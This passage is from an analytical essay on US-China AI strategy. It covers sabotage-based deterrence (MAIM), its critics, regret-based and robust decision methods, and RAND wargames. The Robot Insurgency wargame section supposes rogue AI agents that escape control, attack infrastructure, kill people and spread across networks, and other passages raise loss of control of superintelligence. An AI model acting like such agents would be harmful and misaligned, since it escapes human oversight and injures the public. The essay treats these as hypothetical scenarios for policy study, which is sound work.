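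The formula also helps with an objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having it sabotaged, since it ends up without the programme either way. If that is exactly right, *K* and *R* are zero and the condition becomes *s* × *G* > *G*, which no probability can satisfy, so the rival loses nothing by trying. Sabotage can deter only if a failed attempt leaves the rival worse off than not trying.

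Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful even against a rival that won't give up. The rival has to spend heavily on protection, and it may choose less dangerous research methods to avoid provoking an attack. Refusing all inspection also reveals something about its intentions. The spending alone can restore deterrence. In the row with hardened facilities, the rival gains 19 more than it expects to lose, so it does better to hold back if the hardening costs more than 19.

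### Is the prize really dominance?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the first state with superintelligence would dominate other states. Progress might stay steady enough for rivals to keep up, China could probably steal the leading model, and nuclear forces might survive any attack. Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that superintelligence will probably emerge through many small steps and reach some fields long before others.

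Defenders answer that a recursion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in capability. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that most leading AI companies plan to automate their research, and think that no government can base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

If the rival stands to gain less from its AI programme than MAIM assumes, it is easier to deter, but the threatening state also has less to fear and so is less likely to carry out its threat. IAPS gives one reason the threatening state might be less afraid. A rival able to defeat any opponent might still choose not to use its advantage if victory would do it too much harm, for instance through lost trade or a few surviving warheads reaching its cities.

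Sabotage is also a weaker deterrent when the prize is very large. With *K* at 40 and no retaliation, sabotage has to succeed 71 per cent of the time to deter a rival seeking a prize of 100, but 91 per cent of the time for a prize of 400. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic. He argues that sabotage probably only delays a programme, and that delay won't discourage a government that thinks its survival depends on being first. The threatening state would then have to threaten things other than AI, as in the fourth row of the table. Threats to punish are usually more dangerous than threats to make an attempt fail, because they widen the conflict. Abecassis accepts that a high chance of failure might deter cautious leaders even when the average result favours trying.

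### Finding a red line

A red line is an action that a state says will trigger its response. According to MIRI's essay, a red line is useful only if the rival can't reach the dangerous result without crossing it, the state that set it can tell when the rival has crossed it, and both sides know where it is.

Developers already use AI in their research and will use it more each year, so a rival can approach the line that Hendrycks suggests, fully automated AI research, in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. The line also comes very late. Drawing it earlier is hard because a model trained to write ordinary software will usually be better at AI research as well. A foreign government would also have to judge a new model's abilities from a distance, when even its developers can't predict them exactly and often find ways to improve the model after training.

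Abecassis also finds MAIM circular. Under MAIM, states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state needs something like inspections before it can credibly threaten to respond to a hidden project. It could threaten other targets to get inspectors in, but that would be riskier. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges.

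Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. The United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. States can clarify vague lines through talks, and if talks fail, the first small act of sabotage shows the rival that it has gone too far. They accept that "AGI" means too little to serve as a threshold.

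Their example shows that a state can be vague about its response, but it is less useful for understanding detection. Everyone would notice a national blackout, so the only uncertainty would be what Washington did next. A rival running a secret AI project may also doubt that anyone will notice it, and that doubt lowers *s* in the table.

The time available to respond matters as much as where the line is drawn. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say that states must be able to detect and respond to a dangerous project faster than its owner can complete it. A government that takes three months to notice a recursion and two more to act would be in time if the recursion lasted eight months, but far too late if it lasted six weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion lasting months to years, whereas Abecassis takes seriously the possibility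 that it would last days to weeks.

Both critiques suggest drawing the line at an earlier stage of AI development. MIRI's essay proposes limits on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Outsiders can monitor these activities more easily, but limiting them would also delay useful AI. Barnett and Scher suggest that states could dismantle data centres and chip plants so that a secret project would take longer, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922.

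Poor visibility can also lead a state to attack a rival that has done nothing wrong. Suppose the threatening state would mistakenly attack one restrained rival in three, and each rival attacked would lose 60 in data centres and other damage. A rival that holds back then loses 20 on average. In the starting example, it would do slightly better to continue, because restraint no longer keeps it safe. The RAND critics feared that two states watching each other like this would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

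Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would produce these dangers with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since a frightened government may attack whether or not it has announced a policy. But an announced policy might make leaders feel obliged to act on a doubtful report. It might also let a rival back down before anyone attacks, and nobody has shown which effect would be larger.

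### Can the threatening state carry it out?

Earlier evidence suggested that sabotage and bombing delay a capable state by months at best. Critics of MAIM add that if someone corrupts a training run, the developer can go back to an earlier saved version. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis took part in, players for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides carried on more slowly. He had not seen an exercise in which spying, cyberattacks or even missiles halted AI development, though he admits that his sample is small. The RAND critics say that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

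Sabotage might still reduce the value of a programme it couldn't stop. IAPS suggests that China could make the US armed forces afraid to rely on an American model by hiding a flaw in it, or merely by claiming to have done so. This would lower *G* in the inequality even if training finished on time.

That kind of sabotage may get harder with use. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage could work at all, since each attack uses up a method and defenders learn from it. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert action, missiles would be the only threat left. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed a secret project was inside.

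A state threatened with sabotage can also deter it by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Washington could strengthen their fear of war by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. In the original worked example, interdiction was sometimes the best response but an attack never was, so a rival that made the same calculation would believe a threat to sabotage its computers but not a threat to bomb them.

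Hendrycks and Khoja think critics are wrong to expect MAIM to meet the same conditions as MAD, which needed nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and a clear idea of whom to hit back. MAIM needs neither, they argue, because the sabotage comes before the rival has finished its AI project and can deter even if nobody knows who did it. This is a fair answer to the objection about attribution, but it doesn't address the fear of retaliation, because the rival may guess correctly who was responsible, or guess wrongly and punish someone else.

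More than one state could threaten sabotage. Russia has little hope of winning an AI race and might be more willing than China to use it. Suppose two states each watched the rival as poorly as in the second row of the table. If each state's chance of missing the project were independent of the other's, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them stopped it. The rival's expected loss would rise from 66 to 109.6, and it would hold back. In practice, a project that escaped one intelligence service would probably escape the other too, and two nervous states would make more mistaken attacks than one.

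The rival also needs to know that the state threatening it won't win if the rival holds back. In the starting example, deterrence fails if the rival expects to lose more than 18.8 by stopping while the other side continues. IAPS expects that China would provoke the US to escalate if it sabotaged US projects while expanding its own. IAPS also says that a China frightened enough to use sabotage would probably accept limits on itself. The threat might therefore work best as part of an agreement.

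### Locks that stop terrorists but let rivals in

MAIM is part of a strategy that also tries to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. The two aims conflict. Barnett and Scher say security must be strong enough to stop non-state groups from stealing a model, yet weak enough for states to see and sabotage each other's progress.

In principle, security could be strong enough to stop a terrorist group but not a major intelligence service, which can do much more. Specialists grade AI security on a five-level scale, and the top level requires withstanding the most determined operations of the strongest states. *Against racing to AGI* reports that people generally placed AI companies at level two or three in 2025. IAPS suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not aim for level five, so that foreign governments can still monitor the work and don't have to resort to missile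 strikes.

That room could shrink if AI made hacking much easier, because small groups might soon manage what only states can do today. Leaving an opening for China would also let in every other country with a similarly skilled intelligence service. A service able to corrupt a model could probably copy it too, which would give terrorists another copy to steal. The commenter defending MAIM was fairly relaxed about theft between states and called it arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between them.

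States could instead guard the model's files closely while leaving the buildings exposed. The MAIM proposal already calls for data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. Barnett and Scher wonder whether there is an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers", some agreed way for each side to disable the other's machines. But a rival still couldn't see what the computers inside an exposed building were doing. And if the network were otherwise secure, the rival would again have to choose between physical attack and doing nothing.

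### Restraint and resilience instead

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes an alternative called "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack or sabotage each other's AI progress. Washington would support the promise by being open about its intentions and restrained in its use of new AI capabilities. It would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would make the country harder to hurt by protecting infrastructure, improving cybersecurity, and hiding, dispersing and strengthening its AI facilities.

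He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. He thinks that secure retaliatory forces, which also inspired Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, kept the peace, and that a threat to strike first would bring back the danger those forces had reduced.

In the inequality, MAIM is meant to increase what the rival loses by continuing. Mazarr's approach reduces what the rival gains, since a resilient country is harder to dominate, and makes restraint safer for the rival. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives a more self-interested reason for resilience. It compares the competition to a marathon in which countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that copes well with accidents gains an advantage over one that doesn't.

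Mazarr wants AI facilities dispersed and protected, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque and heavily hardened race would invite panic. As noted earlier, rivals can misread underground data centres, so they could see a resilience programme as a bid for dominance.

Mazarr's argument also depends on progress being gradual. He accepts that a single profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change leaders' calculations. A promise not to interfere would then be hardest to keep. Like the promises of restraint discussed earlier, it would be most credible when the stakes were lowest. A government could make the promise and secretly prepare for sabotage in case it failed, but if the rival discovered the preparations, it would have little reason to trust the promise.

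Resilience also offers little protection if a developer loses control of a superintelligence. Barnett and Scher note that even if the two countries stopped trying to dominate each other, they might still rush ahead for economic reasons and build a system that nobody could control. Barnett and Scher would prefer an international agreement to halt frontier AI development, with monitoring to enforce it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that wary states won't accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and see deterrence as a step towards such an agreement.

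### How governments have behaved

Around the start of 2026, Mazarr judged that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay ahead, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw no serious strategic disadvantage approaching. In its 2025 essay, MIRI had asked why, if the logic of MAIM was so strong, states had not already gone beyond export controls to threaten or sabotage each other's projects.

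Washington's and Beijing's conduct later in 2026 fits Mazarr's judgement reasonably well. Governments that believed their survival depended on the next few months of AI progress would probably not have approved H200 sales to China, as Washington did, or kept most of the chips out, as Beijing did. The two governments' September statements on AI talks put no limit on training, so they don't set the kind of red line that MAIM needs.

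Secret preparations could be much further along than public policy. As Hendrycks and Khoja say, intelligence services need little excuse to spy on foreign AI projects, and military cyber commands need little excuse to plan attacks on data centres. Such plans would give a president the option of sabotage in a crisis, but they can't deter a rival that doesn't suspect they exist.

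## How can a state choose when the odds are disputed?

Whether a state should threaten sabotage or merely prepare depends partly on how soon its rival could succeed, and forecasts of AGI differ by decades. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that the "first general AI system" would arrive in October 2032. Experts surveyed that spring by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median year of 2050, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That date assumed that AGI would arrive before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 per cent likely. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of AI companies expect models to keep improving predictably as developers make them larger. If they're right, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years, but other researchers are more sceptical.

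Some of this gap comes from definitions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A state might have reason to worry about a rival's AI long before the AI met such a demanding standard.

Experts at the discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists noted that forecasts of the time until AGI had shortened, and saw this as a reason to plan early. An official who expects the forecasts to keep shortening should already have moved her own estimate earlier, since she is predicting that she will later expect AGI to arrive sooner than she now does.

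Averaging disputed forecasts can lead a state to a policy that every adviser thinks is a mistake. Suppose one adviser puts the chance that the rival succeeds within two years at 5 per cent, another puts it at 60 per cent, and both put the loss at 200. In the worked example, the first adviser should recommend negotiation and the second should recommend an attack. At the average of 32.5 per cent, the best single response is interdiction, which neither adviser would recommend.

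The advisers may also disagree about what AGI would do, and averaging two dates can't settle that. Analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" for decisions where the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or the right model. They have developed several methods for comparing options without first agreeing on the odds.

### Choosing by regret

Regret, in the technical sense, is how much worse a state does with the option it chose than it would have done with the best option for the future that actually arrives:

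regret(*a*, *s*) = *L*(*a*, *s*) − min over *b* of *L*(*b*, *s*)

Here *L*(*a*, *s*) is the loss from option *a* in future *s*, and *b* runs over all the options. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax regret rule, which chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

The table applies the rule to three futures. In two, the rival's programme is dangerous, meaning it would succeed within two years if nobody acted. Its success would cause the deciding state a loss of 200 in one and 50 in the other. In the third future, the programme is harmless. Each cell gives the loss, with the regret in brackets.

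| Response | Dangerous, stakes 200 | Dangerous, stakes 50 | Harmless | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare only | 200 (100) | 50 (12) | 0 (0) | 100 |
| Negotiate | 151 (51) | 38.5 (0.5) | 1 (1) | 51 |
| Export controls | 143 (43) | 38 (0) | 3 (3) | 43 |
| Interdict | 128 (28) | 38 (0) | 8 (8) | 28 |
| Attack | 100 (0) | 55 (17) | 40 (40) | 40 |

Interdiction has the smallest maximum regret, 28, although it is never the sole best option, since it ties with export controls in the middle column. A more pessimistic rule, minimising the largest possible loss, would lead the state to attack, because its loss from attacking never exceeds 100. Regret is a fairer test in one respect, because it also counts what the state gives up by attacking a harmless programme.

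The figures of 8 and 40 include an average allowance for retaliation. Suppose the analyst adds a fourth future, in which the programme is harmless and either interdiction or attack starts a war, for a total loss of 400. The largest regret for each of those two options rises to 400, which leaves export controls with the lowest maximum, at 43. Any war that brings the total loss above 43 is enough to change the choice. If only an attack would start a war, the state should still interdict.

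The rule ignores probabilities, so it gives a one-in-a-million war as much influence as a likely one. Somebody therefore has to decide which futures are too far-fetched to list in the table, and that is a judgement about probability even if nobody writes down a number. Two officials who have agreed to stop arguing about probabilities can still disagree about which futures to include.

The choice can also depend, perversely, on which options are listed. Suppose there are three futures again, but interdicting a harmless programme causes a loss of 20 because the mistake becomes public. If attack isn't on the list, the largest regret is 15 for export controls and 20 for interdiction, so the state chooses controls. If an official adds attack for completeness, the largest regrets become 43 for controls and 28 for interdiction, so the state chooses interdiction. Nobody wants to attack in either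 case, but listing the option makes controls look worse because the analyst now compares them with what bombing would have achieved in the most dangerous future.

Adding a sensible option can help a lot more. By the earlier figures, negotiation and export controls together cost 4 and leave 52.5 per cent of the danger. When this pair is added to the original five responses, the pair's largest regret is only 9, and the fourth future doesn't raise it. That result depends on both measures working as well as the example assumes, and the record of the actual talks gives little reason to expect that.

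### Testing one plan in many futures

Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for the conditions that would make it fail. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The analyst runs the plan through many simulated futures, without saying how likely any of them is, and marks those in which it does unacceptably badly. She then looks for what the bad futures have in common, changes the plan to deal with them and runs it again. Officials have to consider likelihood only at the end, and only for the bad conditions that remain, which is a much narrower question than whether AGI will arrive by 2032.

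RAND researchers used the method with a water agency in southern California. They found that the agency's long-term plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: the region became drier, climate change cut the supply of imported water, and less rain reached the groundwater. The agency could start looking for measures against that combination without an agreed climate forecast.

A small version can be built from the worked example. Suppose the state has ruled out an attack and wants to test the plan of talks plus export controls. If the state only prepares, its expected loss is 20 if the danger is low and 150 if it is high. Talks and controls each either work as the example assumed or have no effect. The rival retaliates against the controls either lightly, at no extra cost, or heavily, at an extra cost of 15, perhaps by withholding rare earths. Together, these possibilities make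 16 futures. For each future, the table shows how much worse the plan does than the best option, which may be the plan itself or one of the single responses.

| | Low danger, light retaliation | Low danger, heavy retaliation | High danger, light retaliation | High danger, heavy retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both measures work | 0 | 13.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the talks work | 3 | 18 | 18.5 | 33.5 |
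| Only the controls work | 1 | 13 | 11 | 26 |
| Neither works | 4 | 19 | 56 | 71 |

If the state will tolerate a regret of up to 10, the plan is acceptable in six futures and fails in ten. When the danger is low, the plan fails only if retaliation is heavy, because the state has then suffered badly for slowing a programme that was unlikely to hurt it. When the danger is high, the plan fails whenever either measure does nothing, however heavy the retaliation, because the state should have interdicted.

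The description of the two ways to fail is the useful result, because officials can use it to decide what to find out and what to prepare for. The count of ten out of 16 isn't a probability of failure, since an analyst could raise it by adding five more kinds of heavy retaliation without learning anything about Beijing.

A rival can also exploit that description, a risk that does not arise in planning for Californian weather. If Beijing learned that Washington would give up its controls when retaliation was heavy, it would have good reason to retaliate heavily.

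### Plans that change on a signal

Since the plan fails in different ways, the state might do better to start with it and change course when it sees which kind of future it is in. James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed a method of this kind, called assumption-based planning, for the US Army. They identified which of a plan's assumptions might fail, and for each one they looked for a signpost, an event or measurement that would warn planners it was failing.

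The plan to protect London from the Thames takes a similar approach. The Environment Agency monitors sea level and several other indicators, and can bring forward or delay large works, such as a new barrier, in response. It therefore doesn't have to settle now on a forecast of the sea level in 2100.

For talks and controls, one signpost would be heavy Chinese retaliation while there was little evidence of a dangerous programme, and the prepared response might be to trade away the newest controls. Another would be a Chinese developer matching the latest American models with much less compute than the controls were meant to allow, which would suggest that a shortage of chips was no longer holding it back. Signs that Chinese AI systems had taken over most of the research on their successors would be a reason to prepare for interdiction. If the government could make these changes instantly and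 without any loss, the plan would never be more than 4 points worse than the best choice in the table.

Real changes are slower and more expensive. China might keep its restrictions in place after Washington lifted its own, and the evidence of automated research might arrive too late or never. A signpost has the same weaknesses as the alarms discussed earlier. It also needs an official who is obliged to act on it, because otherwise the people who wrote the plan can decide that the signal doesn't count when it comes.

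RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) argues that leaders must be ready to adapt their plans whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI, because events could force choices on them this decade. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 can easily accept that advice if it means drafting a rule to keep in reserve, but less easily if it means building data centres that the country may not need.

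### What happens when people play it out

Every method so far depends on someone thinking of the right futures and the right options. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people can't list things that would never occur to them. Exercises are one way to address this, because other players bring ideas that the analyst didn't have.

RAND has run a series of exercises called "Day After AGI", which cover a wide range of crises, unlike the one CNAS has proposed. Each lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people play the senior officials who advise the American president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They respond to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, then learn how it has developed and respond again. After the team had run 52 sessions of nine scenarios, Girven wrote on its behalf that "the goal is not prediction but preparedness". The team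 has since run hundreds of sessions, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

In the Two Moonshots scenario, described earlier, China tries to reach AGI within a year and an American company then claims to have achieved it. RAND ran the scenario six times. Players often wanted to help American developers by investing capital, relaxing energy rules or giving them access to government data, some of it classified, but they disagreed about how much risk to accept in relations with China. Those who thought the first country with AGI would keep a lasting advantage gave more serious consideration to measures that might speed up American work but make a crisis less stable. They also wanted to act so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures.

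Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended hindering China or accelerating at home. Those who worried more about safety would have given up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Agreeing on a date for AGI wouldn't have ended either dispute, because one is about what AGI would do to the balance of power and the other is largely about which disaster would be worse.

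The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on American vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks hit other countries, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's computers.

In the four runs that RAND describes, the best responses to different culprits were incompatible, because Washington could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Players said that a Chinese attack would be an act of war, and they would want to move forces quickly to forestall China elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players would want China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help at once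 to lock down networks.

In a regret table for that week, both confronting China and trusting it would carry high regret if the United States was wrong about who had attacked. Confronting China over a rogue AI's actions would lose the partner the United States needed most, while trusting China after a Chinese attack could leave Taiwan exposed. The players looked for what they called "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have penetrated, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. "Low-regret" would be more accurate, since cutting off a data centre also hurts the people who depend on it.

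Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them act more aggressively. The earlier real options argument favoured waiting, but these players had just seen a city attacked.

In every run, once players knew that a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted a back channel to Beijing that was already in place. The incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026 could serve that purpose if officials on both sides practise using it.

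Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a different game, in which teams play several governments, usually including those of China and the United States. According to the game's developers, companies in it tend to stress safety to governments but often give it less priority internally. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes turn to military action to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system.

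### How far to trust an exercise

Such results show that informed people can persuade themselves to attack, but not how often real leaders would. Players don't face the real consequences of ordering a strike, and designers who want an interesting game have reason to write scenarios that force hard choices. RAND's team deliberately emphasised loss of control in Robot Insurgency because the possible harm is so large. The players' concern about rogue AI is therefore no evidence that a rogue AI attack is likely.

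The groups also varied greatly. By RAND's count, 50 people took part in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 of them current or former government officials. One run had 11 officials and no analysts, while another had one official and 11 analysts. RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs. Even if all the players had behaved as real leaders would, four runs are too few to measure how often something happens. An outcome with a 30 per cent chance of occurring in each run has a 24 per cent chance of not appearing in any of the four.

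Everyone in these RAND exercises advises the American president, so nobody plays Beijing. The exercises can reveal that American officials lack a plan or disagree about its purpose, but not how China would respond to it, and several of the earlier calculations depend on that response. A game with Chinese officials or experts in the Chinese roles would provide better evidence, though they might have their own reasons not to reveal how Beijing would behave.

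Exercises provide much more convincing evidence of gaps in a government's preparations. If officials in several groups all ask who could identify the source of an AI attack within hours, and none of the participants knows, the government probably has a problem. It can check by asking the agencies concerned, without having to believe that the scenario will ever happen.

### A plan to ride out the rival's success

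Frelinger and Mueller designed their "AGI Rideout" strategy to be useful whatever course AGI takes. It aims to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, not to win the race or slow it. Besides the resilience measures described earlier, the United States would develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military forces, which may change quickly.

The regret table shows why this could be a robust plan. Suppose Rideout costs 10 and halves the loss from a rival's success. The state then loses 110 if the programme is dangerous and the stakes are 200, 35 if the stakes are 50, and 10 if the programme is harmless. Compared with the five single responses, Rideout's largest regret is 10, and it stays at 10 when the future with the accidental war is added. Rideout would need to remove only about a third of the loss to do better than export controls.

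China could use the same reasoning. A state that expects to stay behind for a while gains more from limiting the harm than one that expects to win. A Chinese effort to limit the harm would probably worry Washington less than an attempt to sabotage American laboratories, although weapons designed to defeat American AI-enabled forces would still look threatening.

Resilience may fail in the scenario where the state needs it most. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* wasn't written about Rideout, but it criticises the Cold War comparison that the strategy draws on. Nuclear deterrence became mutual because the second superpower got the bomb before the first could use its monopoly to dominate. *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the first state with AGI might keep its monopoly almost indefinitely, with fatal results for the loser.

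If that is right, Rideout might halve a loss of 50 but do nothing about a loss of 200. The state would then lose 210 in the most dangerous future, a regret of 110, which is worse than if it had only prepared. The best available reply is Fearon's argument that a state with a secure nuclear force isn't helpless even if its rival has the only AGI, so resilience should still help. The case for Rideout therefore depends a good deal on whether an AGI could disarm a nuclear power.

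A cautious state could reduce the risk by adding talks and export controls, which goes beyond what Frelinger and Mueller propose. The combination would cost 14. If resilience failed completely against the larger danger, but the other two measures worked as assumed, the loss would be 119 and the regret 19. The state would be spreading its spending across several partly successful measures because it doesn't know which will fail, much as an investor holds different kinds of asset.

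### Three questions and eight worlds

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, offers a set of eight possible futures. Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, wrote it with Tal Feldman, who used to build AI systems for the government. The futures combine two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI will progress to superintelligence or reach a plateau, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier.

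| World | Superintelligence within reach? | Catching up | China racing? | What Washington would mainly do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider a national crash programme; tighten export controls as far as possible; manage shared risks with China |
| Two | Yes | Hard | No | Protect its lead; slow down where safety requires; share access with allies |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Yes | Keep up with the frontier while building defences; work with China against spread to terrorists |
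| Four | Yes | Easy | No | Hold back, or use a brief lead to strengthen defences or block others |
| Five | No | Hard | Yes | Fund research and industry for the long term; spread American systems abroad |
| Six | No | Hard | No | Concentrate on safety and public benefits; bring partners into its AI systems |
| Seven | No | Easy | Yes | Compete to spread its systems; release or license safe ones widely |
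| Eight | No | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the normal choice abroad |

Sullivan and Feldman want officials to take the world they think most likely as a base case and test each policy against it. Officials would then hedge against the worst worlds, especially World One, by asking which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse and which would do damage if the base case were wrong. Intelligence agencies would update the odds by watching the pace of progress, how quickly others copy new capabilities and where China invests. These are signposts in the sense used earlier. The government would also have a plan ready for each world.

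Electricity, skilled researchers and basic science are useful in all eight worlds. Export controls are less dependable. They are valuable in Worlds One and Five, but almost useless if catching up is easy because China has built its own chips. In World Seven they might even hold back American exports while doing little to stop China.

The method still starts with a base case, and choosing one depends on the disputed probabilities. An official who expects superintelligence within five years will start from one of the first four worlds, and one who expects a plateau will start from one of the last four. Hedging has limits because the worlds sometimes call for opposite and irreversible actions. If Washington believed it was in World Seven, it might release its models for anyone to download, and it could not take them back if it turned out to be in World One.

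The three answers also affect one another, as the essay acknowledges. For example, China would probably start racing if superintelligence looked close. Suppose the chance that superintelligence is within reach is 40 per cent, and the chance that catching up is hard is 50 per cent regardless of the other answers. If China has an 80 per cent chance of racing when superintelligence is within reach and a 40 per cent chance when it isn't, World One has a probability of 16 per cent. An analyst who used China's overall 56 per cent chance of racing would get only 11 per cent, understating the probability of the most dangerous world by almost a third.

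Asking different questions would produce a different set of worlds. An earlier RAND report also describes eight futures, but bases them on whether a few actors or many develop and own AGI. Segal wants American strategy to allow for the possibility that companies, as well as states, will hold much of the power. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that if superintelligence becomes achievable, analysts should ask whether it is beneficial or dangerous. A state considering sabotage needs to ask that now, because it may have reason to fear its own programme too.

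A planner in Beijing would have to change the third question, because American companies say openly that they are racing. China doesn't know how Washington would use a lead. If catching up is easy, Beijing can wait and copy. It has most reason to consider an attack if superintelligence is within reach, catching up is hard and it expects Washington to use a lead against China's survival. American export controls make catching up harder, as intended, so a policy that looks robust from Washington could move China closer to the conditions under which it would attack.
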